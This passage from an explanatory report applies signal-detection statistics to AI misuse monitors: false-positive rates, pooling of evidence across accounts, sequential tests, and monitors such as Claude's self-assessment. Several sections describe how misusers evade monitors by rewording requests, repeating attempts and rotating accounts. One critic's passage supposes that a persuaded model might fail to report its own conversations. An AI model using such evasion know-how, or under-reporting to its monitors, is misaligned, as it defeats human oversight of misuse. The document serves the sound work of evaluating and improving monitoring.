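A perfect result on 10,000 prompts therefore can't show that a monitor's false-positive rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The invented service needs a rate of about 8 in a million, nearly forty times lower. Showing that would take about 385,000 benign conversations without a false flag. A monitor that just met the requirement would pass this test only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about thirteen times lower than the requirement.

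Monitor testers can't shorten the test by calculating the tail, as radar engineers do, and they can't assume that a large sample of real traffic is all benign. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 385,000 would contain about four harmful ones. Someone would have to read each flagged conversation and decide whether it was harmful before counting the flag as false.

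## Can weak evidence be added up, as a receiver adds up a weak signal?

Weak evidence can be added up if its errors are mostly independent and the monitor knows which pieces belong together. If each conversation separates harmful from benign users by 1.35 standard deviations, fifteen conversations with independent errors could together reach the 5.1 that the invented service needs. But if the errors on one account have a correlation of just 0.1, the separation will never exceed about 4.3, however many conversations are combined.

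### How a receiver integrates

Suppose a monitor adds up N scores from one source. If the source is harmful, each score is higher by d′ on average, so the total is higher by N × d′. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only to √N. The separation of the total is therefore

N × d′ / √N = √N × d′

Since d′² corresponds to a power ratio, ten times as many observations gain 10 dB.

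In an example from Analog Devices, a mobile-phone base station receives a voice call of 12,200 bits per second in a channel 3.84 MHz wide. The phone sends each bit as about 315 short pulses, called chips, in a pattern of pluses and minuses that the base station also has. Reading bits with an error rate of 0.1% requires an SNR of 5 dB per bit. Adding up the chips in each bit raises the SNR by 25 dB, so the SNR in the channel can be as low as −20 dB, where the noise is a hundred times as strong as the signal.

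At −20 dB, the signal's amplitude on each chip is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The receiver uses the pattern as a matched filter, which gives every chip of the signal the same sign. Adding 315 chips then increases the signal 315-fold but the noise's standard deviation only √315, or about 18, times. Their ratio rises from 0.1 to about 1.8, or about 5 dB.

A receiver must know a weak signal's pattern to add it up, because otherwise the signal's positive and negative values would cancel. A monitor instead has a classifier trained to recognize harm, and account names and timestamps that suggest which requests belong together. Both are rough guides. One account, for example, can mix harmful and innocent conversations.

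### Pooling an account's conversations

In Karne's tests on Gemma 4, the harmful requests that the model answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5 benign standard deviations above the benign mean. If 1.35 is typical, reaching 5.1 standard deviations would take (5.1/1.35)², or about 14.3, independent conversations, so 15 would be enough.

Conversations on one account are unlikely to be independent, however. A penetration tester's innocent conversations will tend to score high, month after month. Suppose each benign score is the sum of a part that is the same for every conversation on the account and a part that varies. If the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the variance, any two scores from the account have a correlation of ρ. Averaging N scores shrinks the varying part but leaves the shared part alone:

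separation of the average = d′ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As N grows, this approaches d′/√ρ, which is 4.3 for a d′ of 1.35 and a correlation ρ of 0.1. The table shows recall at the invented service's false-positive rate of about 8 in a million.

| Conversations pooled | Separation, independent errors | Recall | Separation, correlation 0.1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.1% | 1.35 | 0.1% |
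| 5 | 3.0 | 10% | 2.6 | 4% |
| 15 | 5.2 | 82% | 3.4 | 17% |
| 100 | 13.5 | over 99.9% | 4.1 | 41% |
| No limit | No limit | 100% | 4.3 | 48% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the number of conversations needed from 15 to 48, and above about 0.07 no number of conversations would give a separation of 5.1. An operator could reduce the correlation by comparing each account with its own past. That would help with an account that changes hands, but not with one that was harmful from its first day.

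Pooling also changes the base rate, because the monitor now judges accounts. Suppose that over 15 days the service has 10 million accounts with 15 conversations each, and that 1,500 of the 150 million conversations are harmful. The requirement for 78% recall and 50% precision then depends on who sends them:

| Source of the 1,500 harmful conversations | Required separation | Separation from adding 15 independent scores |
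|---|---|---|
| 100 accounts, 15 each | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 500 accounts, 3 each | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,500 accounts, 1 each | 4.5 | 0.35 |

When more accounts are harmful, the base rate per account is higher, so the required separation falls a little. But the separation achieved by adding scores falls much more, because each total now comes mostly from innocent conversations. With one harmful conversation per account, pooling does worse than scoring conversations one at a time.

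### Deciding as the evidence arrives

An operator can decide whether to flag an account as evidence arrives, without waiting for a fixed number of conversations. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on AI agents that reuse what they have learned, traces the standard method to Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. The test adds each observation's log-likelihood ratio to a running total. It stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit, and the operator flags the account at the upper limit or clears it at the lower one.

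For 78% recall and the same false-positive rate, Wald's formulas give limits of about 11.5 and −1.5. With a d′ of 1.35, a harmful conversation adds 0.91 on average (d′²/2) and a benign one subtracts the same amount. The test would typically clear a benign account after two or three conversations and would take about ten, instead of 15, to reach a decision on a harmful one. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, if the observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

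The trouble with clearing an account is that someone may steal its password the next day. E. S. Page's cumulative sum test (CUSUM), from 1954, never clears anyone for good. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to find the point at which a model becomes confident of an answer, gives the rule as

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

where Zᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio of observation i. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Since S can't fall below zero, a long innocent history earns an account no credit. The rule is equivalent to trying every possible starting point and keeping the largest total, so the operator needn't know when the misuse began.

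With h at 11.5 and a d′ of 1.35, the test would flag an account about 13 conversations after it turned harmful. Benign accounts would cause at most one false alarm per 100,000 conversations on average, or 100 a day across the invented service.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to the turns of a single conversation, to catch attackers who build up to a harmful request gradually. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts κ, the average log-odds in benign conversations, and adds the result to a running total. When the total is high but below the alarm threshold, it runs a further check to try to determine whether the conversation is an attack.

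*SafeDream* justifies using CUSUM with a theorem that it minimises detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. But the theorem assumes true log-likelihood ratios, which average below zero on benign data and so pull the running total down. *SafeDream* instead subtracts κ, the benign average, so benign turns average exactly zero. The total then wanders and will eventually reach any threshold. In the account example, subtracting only the benign average would cut the time to a false alarm from over 100,000 conversations to about 94. This may matter little in a short chat but would matter for an agent that runs for days.

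Subtracting too much causes the opposite problem. Suppose the operator designs the test for a d′ of 1.35, but one attacker's conversations score only 0.5 above the benign average. Each of them then lowers the total on average, and an alarm has to wait for a run of luck. It would take about 400 conversations, against about 90 for a test designed for a d′ of 0.5. (*Many Steps into One* cites a published theorem that the delay in such cases is infinite, but questions a step in its proof. With bell-curve scores the delay is finite, though it grows exponentially with the threshold.)

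Some sequential tests control false alarms without assuming independence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one that withdraws an AI system from service if its safety failures exceed a reference rate. The test multiplies likelihood ratios and withdraws the system when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated false-alarm probability. The false-alarm guarantee requires only that, without an attack, the chance of a failure never exceeds the reference rate, whatever has happened so far.

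If the events were a monitor's flags, a penetration tester's account would break that condition, because after several false flags the chance of another is well above the service's average. The operator could raise the reference rate to cover such accounts, but the test would then respond more slowly to every other account.

Security researchers studied the account-level problem before AI monitors existed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* uses a base rate per user, the small share who are hackers, whereas Axelsson's was per log record. The paper works out how long an operator should wait after an alarm before acting on it. Because the optimal policy is hard to implement, the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than common rules such as "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

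One weakness of a three-strike rule is that it ignores unflagged conversations. If a monitor has 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, each flag multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 50, so three flags in a row raise the probability from one in 100,000 to 56%. But a benign account with 15 conversations a day will collect three false flags in about 20 days, along with nearly 300 unflagged conversations. If harmful accounts send mostly harmful conversations, each unflagged conversation roughly halves the odds that the account is harmful.

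### Looking across requests and accounts

All of these tests require the operator to keep a history, which is one reason Anthropic retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. A system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets business customers hold this history themselves. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its automated monitors analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials.

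The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the older safeguards for customers without data retention screened requests one by one, while the new layer looks for patterns across requests. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can retrieve, containing no prompts or responses. Pogorelec's example, from Anthropic's September threat report, is an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

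Neither description of the system includes error rates, but the 30-day window limits how much evidence can be added up. If an account has one harmful conversation a week and no others, the window covers about four, and combining them raises d′ from 1.35 for a single conversation to only 2.7.

Grouping requests by account doesn't help when several accounts work on one task. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gives each request a suspicion score, then clusters it with requests of similar content from any account. If the sum of a cluster's highest scores exceeds a threshold, or one request scores high enough by itself, a language model reads the suspicious requests together to determine whether they form a single campaign. The delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

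They hid simulated cyberattack campaigns in benign traffic and compared this monitor with one that scores each conversation alone:

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversations | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Single conversations | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

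In the equal-width Gaussian model, raising recall from 55% to 66% at that false-positive rate requires increasing d′ from about 2.3 to 2.6, a gain of 1 dB. About a quarter more independent observations would give the same gain. The conversion is rough, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. But the gain is small for a method that can draw on many requests, perhaps because the monitor makes the same errors on similar requests or because clusters include innocent ones.

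Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The invented service has 100,000 benign conversations per harmful one, a thousand times the ratio in their harder test. Refusing 1.5% of the service's benign conversations would stop about 150,000 a day.

### A harmful passage in a long prompt

The same problem arises within a single prompt, where a few harmful tokens may sit among a million harmless ones. The table sets the two probes of Kramár and colleagues described earlier, the plain average and the ten-token window, beside two of their other designs:

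| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 88% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 0% | 82% |

The last design scores every token with 20 separate functions and adds up each function's highest score. It missed nothing, but a long prompt has so many tokens that some will score high by chance.

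As a simplified example, suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, ten of them harmful and side by side. Each token's score has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful tokens score δ higher on average. Adding up the scores for the whole prompt gives a signal of 10δ against noise of √10,000, or 100, so the separation is 0.1δ. Adding up only the ten harmful tokens' scores gives the same signal against noise of √10, which raises the separation to 3.16δ, an improvement of 30 dB.

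The right ten tokens to add aren't known in advance, so the monitor has to try every window. If it divides the prompt into 1,000 windows and keeps the highest score, each window is another chance of a false alarm. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate for one window, but with 1,000 windows nearly every benign prompt would exceed it in at least one. To keep the rate at 1% per prompt, the false-positive rate for each window has to be about one in 100,000, which takes a threshold of about 4.3.

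That is a small loss compared with the 30 dB gained. The windowed monitor catches half the attacks when δ is about 1.35, and the averaging monitor does so when δ is about 23. Letting the windows slide, so that one of them always lines up with the harmful passage, raises the threshold to at most 4.75. For a million-token prompt with 100,000 separate windows, the threshold would be 5.2. It would rise faster if the tails were heavier than Gaussian.

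Windows are the wrong choice when the evidence is spread out. If all 10,000 tokens score slightly higher than normal, averaging them catches half the attacks at a δ of 0.023, while using the highest of 1,000 window scores requires a δ of about 0.34 to catch as many. This choice doesn't arise for the base station, because the pattern specifies exactly where the signal is.

Real attacks come in both forms. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns of conversation, compared with 9% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a classifier, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks. A classifier that reads everything can still miss a short passage. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

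Training can also make a probe give more weight to the relevant parts of a prompt. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention-weighted probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.3% of the hidden attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts. But this training took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts.

They also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, which resembles Wald's test with at most two observations. The cascade treats a prompt as benign if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to the language model, whose verdict is final.

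The probe had an error of 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0% on the weighted error measure that Kramár and colleagues used to set thresholds. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either, and a cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond a certain point increased the error, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on the prompts it classified with high confidence. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers chose the best operating points using the test data, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

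### The SNR wall

Averaging can't remove an error that all the observations share. In the account example, the shared error was the account holder's usual subject matter. Averaging can't correct a wrong estimate of the noise level either, and that error can put a hard limit on what a detector finds.

Engineers who don't know a signal's pattern can still use an energy detector, a receiver that measures the total incoming power and checks whether it exceeds the noise power. If they know the noise power exactly, they can detect even a weak signal by measuring for long enough. At an SNR of −20 dB, the signal raises the total power by 1%, and with half a million independent samples they could measure the power precisely enough to give a d′ of 5.

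In practice nobody knows the noise power exactly. In *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, Tandra and Sahai (2008) showed that small uncertainties in the model create an "SNR wall", a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector can't work reliably however long it listens.

The wall is easy to calculate for an energy detector. Suppose the engineer knows the noise power to within 1 dB, so it lies between 0.794 and 1.259 times its nominal value, and the detector measures a total power of 1.259 times nominal. This could be noise alone at the top of its range, or noise at the bottom of its range plus a signal of 1.259 − 0.794 = 0.465. Listening for longer measures the total more precisely but can't distinguish the two cases. A signal weaker than 0.465 times the nominal noise, or −3.3 dB, can therefore always be mistaken for noise. Knowing the noise to within 0.1 dB would lower the wall only to −13.4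 dB.

The base station works at −20 dB because it has a copy of the signal's pattern. When it multiplies noise by that pattern and adds up the results, the sum averages zero however strong the noise is, so an error in estimating the noise power can't be mistaken for a signal.

A monitor that simply counts flags is like an energy detector. Suppose an operator wants to know whether traffic contains a certain kind of misuse, without identifying the conversations. The monitor has a recall of 78%, and its false-positive rate is somewhere between 1.0% and 1.1%. If it flags 1.1% of traffic, there may be no misuse at all. Or the false-positive rate may be 1.0%, with misuse supplying the rest. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, that second possibility requires

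0.78π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.011

which gives a π of about 0.13%. Any lower rate of misuse can hide in the uncertainty, however much traffic the operator counts. If the false-positive rate could be a tenth off in either direction, from 0.9% to 1.1%, the wall would be twice as high, at 0.26%.

In the invented service, the 0.001% of conversations that are harmful add 78 flags a day to about 100,000 false ones. If the false-positive rate were known exactly, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 315, and after about 260 days the total would be four standard deviations above the number expected from false positives alone. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1% would add 10,000 flags a day, which would hide the 78 however long the count continued.

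The false-positive rate may also be uncertain by more than a tenth, since Karne's thresholds flagged at least twice the intended share of a second collection of conversations. If the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 2%, misuse could make up 1.3% of all traffic without being detectable from the number of flags.

A better classifier lowers the wall, which is roughly the uncertainty in the false-positive rate divided by recall. If the monitor could keep 78% recall at a false-positive rate of 7.8 in a million, again known to within a tenth of its value, the wall would fall to about one harmful conversation in a million, a tenth of the service's actual rate. That would require a d′ of 5.1, as before, and a much larger sample of benign conversations. Measuring a false-positive rate to within about a tenth requires around 100 false positives, which would take 10,000 benign conversations at a rate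 of 1% but nearly 13 million at 7.8 in a million.

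## What changes when the sender adapts to the detector?

A monitor's recall is measured on a test set, and people who want harmful help can send requests unlike those in it. Radio engineers can calculate a worst case even against an intelligent opponent, because the opponent's transmitter has limited power. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how people can word a request, but they still face other constraints, and repeated attempts can leave evidence.

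### Jamming as a game

A jammer sends noise to stop a receiver from picking up a transmitter's signal. Engineers treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. The transmitter chooses a distribution for its signal, with average power at most P, and the jammer chooses one for its noise, with average power at most N. The payoff is the mutual information between the sent and received signals, which determines how many bits can get through.

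This game has a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, as Aras and Courtade (2022), in *Entropy Inequalities and Gaussian Comparisons*, recount. Both sides choose Gaussian distributions, and the rate is

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per sample

Gaussian noise is the jammer's best choice because it has the highest entropy of any noise with the same power, which makes it the least predictable. An engineer who measures the noise power and assumes the noise is Gaussian therefore gets a rate that holds for any noise of that power, provided it is independent of the signal. The receiver doesn't need to know the noise distribution. According to *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (Shomorony and Avestimehr, 2012), a decoder that picks the nearest codeword still achieves the Gaussian rate.

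This is consistent with the earlier finding that heavy-tailed noise requires a much higher threshold, because the two results apply to different situations. A code spreads each message over many samples, so occasional large bursts average out. Without that averaging, a Gaussian calculation can be too optimistic for a monitor that scores one request at a time and allows very few false positives.

The result also depends on what the jammer knows and what the transmitter sends. Shomorony and Avestimehr cite earlier work showing that if the transmitter uses only two signal values, the worst noise is discrete. In *Mutual Information Games in Multi-user Channels with Correlated Jamming*, the best choice for a jammer that knows the signal is a mixture of the users' own signals and Gaussian noise, which can do more damage than independent noise. In *On Optimal Jamming Over an Additive Noise Channel*,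 Akyol, Rose and Başar (2013) describe a defence in a related game. The transmitter flips the sign of its signal at random, using a sequence the receiver also has, so a jammer that copies the message helps the receiver as often as it hurts it. Akyol and colleagues also find that the best jamming noise is generally not Gaussian when the message and background noise aren't.

All of these games limit the jammer's power. Even *Jamming in multiple independent Gaussian channels as a game* (2018), which lets both sides divide their power among several channels, fixes each side's total. Without a limit, the jammer could use Gaussian noise to push the rate as close to zero as it liked. For example, a signal 100 times as strong as the background noise allows 3.3 bits per sample. A jammer as powerful as the transmitter cuts this to 0.5, and one with 100 times the transmitter's power cuts it to 0.007.

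### Limits on a person seeking harmful help

Someone misusing an AI model writes the signal and wants the monitor to miss it. This makes them more like a radio operator hiding from an eavesdropper than a jammer, who controls the noise and wants to ruin someone else's signal. The radio operator can turn down the transmitter's power, but the intended receiver then gets less data.

Similarly, a harmful request still has to obtain something useful. A person could ask a question so innocuous that no monitor would flag it, but the answer might be innocuous too. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) make the same point about spam in *Adversarial Classification*: a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product. This constraint is weakest where benign and harmful requests overlap most. If routine security questions already get the answer an attacker wants, the attacker can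 look innocent without giving up anything useful.

Rewriting a harmful request also doesn't change what other users send, so the scores of benign requests stay the same. Adaptation therefore lowers recall but doesn't affect the false-positive rate until the operator responds.

Recall can fall sharply when misusers adapt to the monitor. The monitor for the invented service had a separation of 5.1 standard deviations and caught 78% of harmful conversations. If misusers lower their average score by one standard deviation, recall falls to 41%, and a drop of two reduces it to 11%. After the one-deviation drop, the operator could restore 78% recall by lowering the threshold by the same amount, but false positives would rise from 7.8 to about 450 per million.

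### Minimax detection

Huber's *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) gives a method for testing between two distributions that aren't known exactly. It assumes that each lies in a known neighbourhood of an idealised model, and uses a minimax test, which makes the worst error over those neighbourhoods as small as possible. In one common neighbourhood, a share ε of the observations can follow any distribution, while the rest follow the model.

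The ordinary test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations, so a single extreme ratio can decide the result. Huber's test restricts each ratio to a fixed range before multiplying. Suppose 19 of an account's 20 conversations have a likelihood ratio of ½ and the other has a ratio of 10 million. The product is about 19, which points towards harm. If Huber's test caps each ratio at 20, the product is about 1/26,000, which points strongly towards innocence.

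Huber wanted to keep a small minority of observations from overriding the majority. That makes sense for instrument readings, where one absurd value is probably a fault. But a misuse monitor often needs to do the opposite, because one unmistakable request for help with a biological weapon should outweigh any number of innocent conversations.

The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood the designer chose. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) says that this choice typically depends on the application, and that a larger neighbourhood gives more robustness but less detection power. The neighbourhood's shape also affects the test. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (Levy, 2007) measures distance from the model by relative entropy, and the resulting test flattens likelihood ratios that are close to one, whereas Huber's test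 limits extreme ratios.

In *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024), an adversary can corrupt a fraction ε of the data. If misusers could perfectly disguise only a tenth of harmful requests (ε = 0.1), a monitor with 78% recall would still catch 70%. But misusers write all of their own requests, so ε could be as high as 1. Harmful requests could then follow any distribution, including the benign one, and no test could guarantee better results than guessing.

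At strict thresholds, even a little uncertainty about benign traffic can greatly increase the false-positive rate. Suppose one benign conversation in 10,000 could come from an unknown distribution. In the worst case, all of these would score above the threshold, raising the false-positive rate from 7.8 to about 108 per million.

### Adversarial classification

Dalvi and colleagues limited the adversary with penalties instead of a neighbourhood. Changing any feature of a spam message carries a penalty, and the spammer disguises the message only if the total penalty is less than the gain from getting it past the filter. When the classifier scores an innocent-looking message, it also accounts for the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into that one. In experiments on spam, this approach could greatly outperform a standard filter.

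The model assumes that both sides know all the costs and that the spammer can't alter innocent messages. It mainly covers one move by each side, in which the spammer adapts to an ordinary filter and the filter then adapts to the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues chose this partly because an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, is generally too hard to compute.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) found equilibria for a simpler game. An attacker gets a reward R from an attack and loses c if the defender detects it. The attacker keeps the reward even if detected, as when an app store removes a malicious app that has already made money. Normal users behave at random, and the attacker can't influence them.

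In this game, the defender has to randomise. If the defender always flagged attacks above a fixed level of reward, the attacker would choose the most rewarding attack just below it. To make the attacker indifferent among several attacks, the probability of detection must rise with the reward:

probability of detection = (R − U)/c

where U is the attacker's average payoff. Suppose detection costs the attacker 10 and three attacks have rewards of 2, 5 and 8. The defender could flag the two larger attacks 30% of the time, only the largest another 30%, and none of them the remaining 40%. The detection probabilities are then 0%, 30% and 60%, and every attack has an average payoff of 2.

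Rarity remains a problem in this game. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and the most rewarding attack looks like something that one benign user in 1,000 does. Even if every attacker chose that attack, flagging the behaviour would flag 100 benign users for every attacker. The defender would flag it only if catching one attacker were worth at least 100 false alarms. Otherwise, attackers could use their most rewarding attack without any risk of detection.

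### Why language has no agreed neighbourhood

Both methods need a list of what the adversary can do, or at least an estimate of how much effort or money each action takes. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers agreed to limit how much the adversary can change a picture, for example to at most 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, so that the altered picture still looks like the original. The limit makes sense because the right answer depends on the picture, so a classifier that gives a different answer after a cat is replaced with a dog isn't shown to be weak.

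Someone asking for harmful help doesn't have to keep their text close to an original, and the model should never give the harmful answer, whatever text they send. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that there are "no meaningful bounds on adversaries" in this setting. Counting changed words would be a poor substitute for counting changed pixels in an image, because a small change in wording can completely alter a request's meaning and very different texts can ask for the same thing.

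Developers can instead measure the adversary's budget in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who pays a red team to attempt to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time, with partial credit for partly useful answers. They then estimate how much longer a harmful project would take with the safeguards in place, and how many novices would still be willing to spend that long.

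Time corresponds to power in jamming, and the partial credit accounts for the requirement that the answer be useful. But the time limit depends on estimates of human skill and determination. The argument holds only if red-team members are, on average, more competent than the novices they stand in for, and it doesn't cover experts. The hours needed can also fall suddenly when someone publishes a new method, so the hypothetical developer continues testing after release.

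### Evidence that people test safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that sophisticated and persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards". One operation sent over twelve thousand test requests. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded.

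That operation was trying to copy Claude's reasoning to train another model, which is a different harm from weapons or hacking. The report also covers only cases that Anthropic detected and considered notable, so it doesn't show how often people test safeguards or how often they succeed unnoticed.

The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity capabilities from Claude Fable but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. It switched to an older Claude model and another company's model, which Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose because they considered the safeguards weaker. Making one model harder to misuse can therefore move the activity elsewhere, so fewer flags on that model wouldn't show that the activity had stopped.

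Operators adapt too. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the high-risk behaviour it found.

### Repeated attempts as evidence

An adaptive sender usually needs several attempts, and each one gives the monitor another chance. If recall is 30% per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that the monitor flags at least one of ten is

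1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

A monitor that misses most individual requests could therefore still find most persistent misusers. On average, though, seven of the ten attempts would go unflagged. The model might refuse some of those, but the calculation gives more reason to expect that the monitor would detect a misuser than that it would prevent harm.

The chance of flagging a repeat sender at least once also depends on whether the monitor's misses are independent. A monitor that misses one version of a request may well miss the next, especially if the sender is learning what works. Suppose recall still averages 30% but varies from person to person, following a beta distribution, a standard model for varying probabilities. If the flags on one person's attempts have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of at least one flag in ten attempts falls to 91%, and with a correlation of 0.3, to 76%. If the monitor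 always catches some people and never catches others, the chance stays at 30% even after ten attempts.

Benign users accumulate flags too. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone with 1,000 independent benign conversations has a 99.996% chance of getting at least one flag and gets ten on average. The misuser with ten attempts averages three. An operator who counted flags without adjusting for usage would be more suspicious of the benign user.

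Correlation concentrates these false flags on fewer people, such as penetration testers. With a correlation of 0.1, only about 35% of such heavy users would ever get a flag, but those who did would average nearly 30 each.

The comparison is fairer if every account has ten conversations. The table assumes that flags are independent, recall is 30%, the false-positive rate is 1%, one account in 100,000 is harmful, and all ten of its conversations are harmful.

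| Flags required | Harmful accounts caught | Benign accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| At least 2 | 85% | 0.43% | 0.2% |
| At least 3 | 62% | 0.011% | 5% |
| At least 4 | 35% | 0.0002% | 64% |

Repetition helps the defender, because a rule that requires only one flag in ten conversations catches 97% of misusers. But the same rule also flags almost a tenth of benign accounts, since benign users have ten chances to be flagged too. At least one flag in ten conversations therefore multiplies the odds of harm by only about 10, whereas a flag on a single randomly chosen conversation multiplies them by 30. Requiring four flags makes most alarms correct but misses about two-thirds of the harmful accounts.

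The calculation also assumes that all ten attempts come from one account. If the operator closes an account at its first flag and the person opens another, an average of 2.3 attempts per account get past the monitor. The total number that get past then depends on how hard accounts are to replace.

In the example from Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. Identity checks make it harder to open a replacement account, and the developer counts each ban as a delay for the misuser. A separate red team estimates the length of that delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

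If replacing an account took three days, someone willing to spend 30 days could use about ten accounts and get about 23 attempts past the monitor. An organisation with 5,000 accounts ready could get nearly 12,000 past it. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

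## What do monitors in service report?

Operators of working monitors publish some of the four error measures but rarely all, and they usually leave out the base rate. Nobody knows which live conversations are harmful, so several operators measure recall against another classifier's labels or on artificial examples.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

One of Anthropic's misuse monitors is the same model that had the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking for a safety assessment. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, its priority for human review and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed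 the conversation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at under 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the separation d′ is 2.33 + 0.77 ≈ 3.1 for all the flagged conversations and 2.33 + 1.55 ≈ 3.9 for the high-priority ones. With the same separations, recall would fall to about 11% and 33% at the invented service's false-positive rate of about 8 in a million.

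However, these numbers all measure agreement with the stronger classifier, and they do not count harm that both miss. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment finds 78% of those, self-assessment's true recall could range from 62%, if it finds none of the harmful conversations the stronger classifier missed, to 82%, if it finds them all.

This test also counts the stronger classifier's false flags as harmful conversations. In the invented service, a reference classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 80 harmful conversations and about 10,000 benign ones. Self-assessment could flag 78% of those conversations and still miss all 80 harmful ones. This case is extreme, because violations of Anthropic's usage policy are presumably much more common than one in 100,000. Some of the conversations counted in self-assessment's 1% false-positive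 rate could also be real misuse that the reference classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

Claude's training may also make it more likely to agree with the stronger classifier in the test. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first trained Claude on example assessments by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, then used reinforcement learning that partly rewarded Claude for assigning priorities close to that model's. If the stronger classifier has blind spots similar to Mythos Preview's, Claude may have learned them too.

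Recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose with model capability, from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest. (The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests presumably used different conversations or labels.) In the Gaussian model, d′ rises from 1.3 to 4.1, a gain of almost 10 dB, which suggests that most of the overlap between the smallest model's scores for harmful and benign conversations came from weaknesses in the classifier. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category barely fell. By contrast, the intrusion detectors in the DARPA evaluation that Axelsson discussed did much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

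The software developer O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that persuades Claude to help might also persuade it not to report the conversation. Recall would then be lowest on the requests Claude answers, a severe form of the selection effect that Karne measured. A small separate classifier understands less but isn't exposed to the persuasion in the same way. But Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer prompts they can recognise as harmful, and self-assessment could catch those. Since each assessment records whether Claude refused, Anthropic could settle much of this by reporting recall on answered requests separately.

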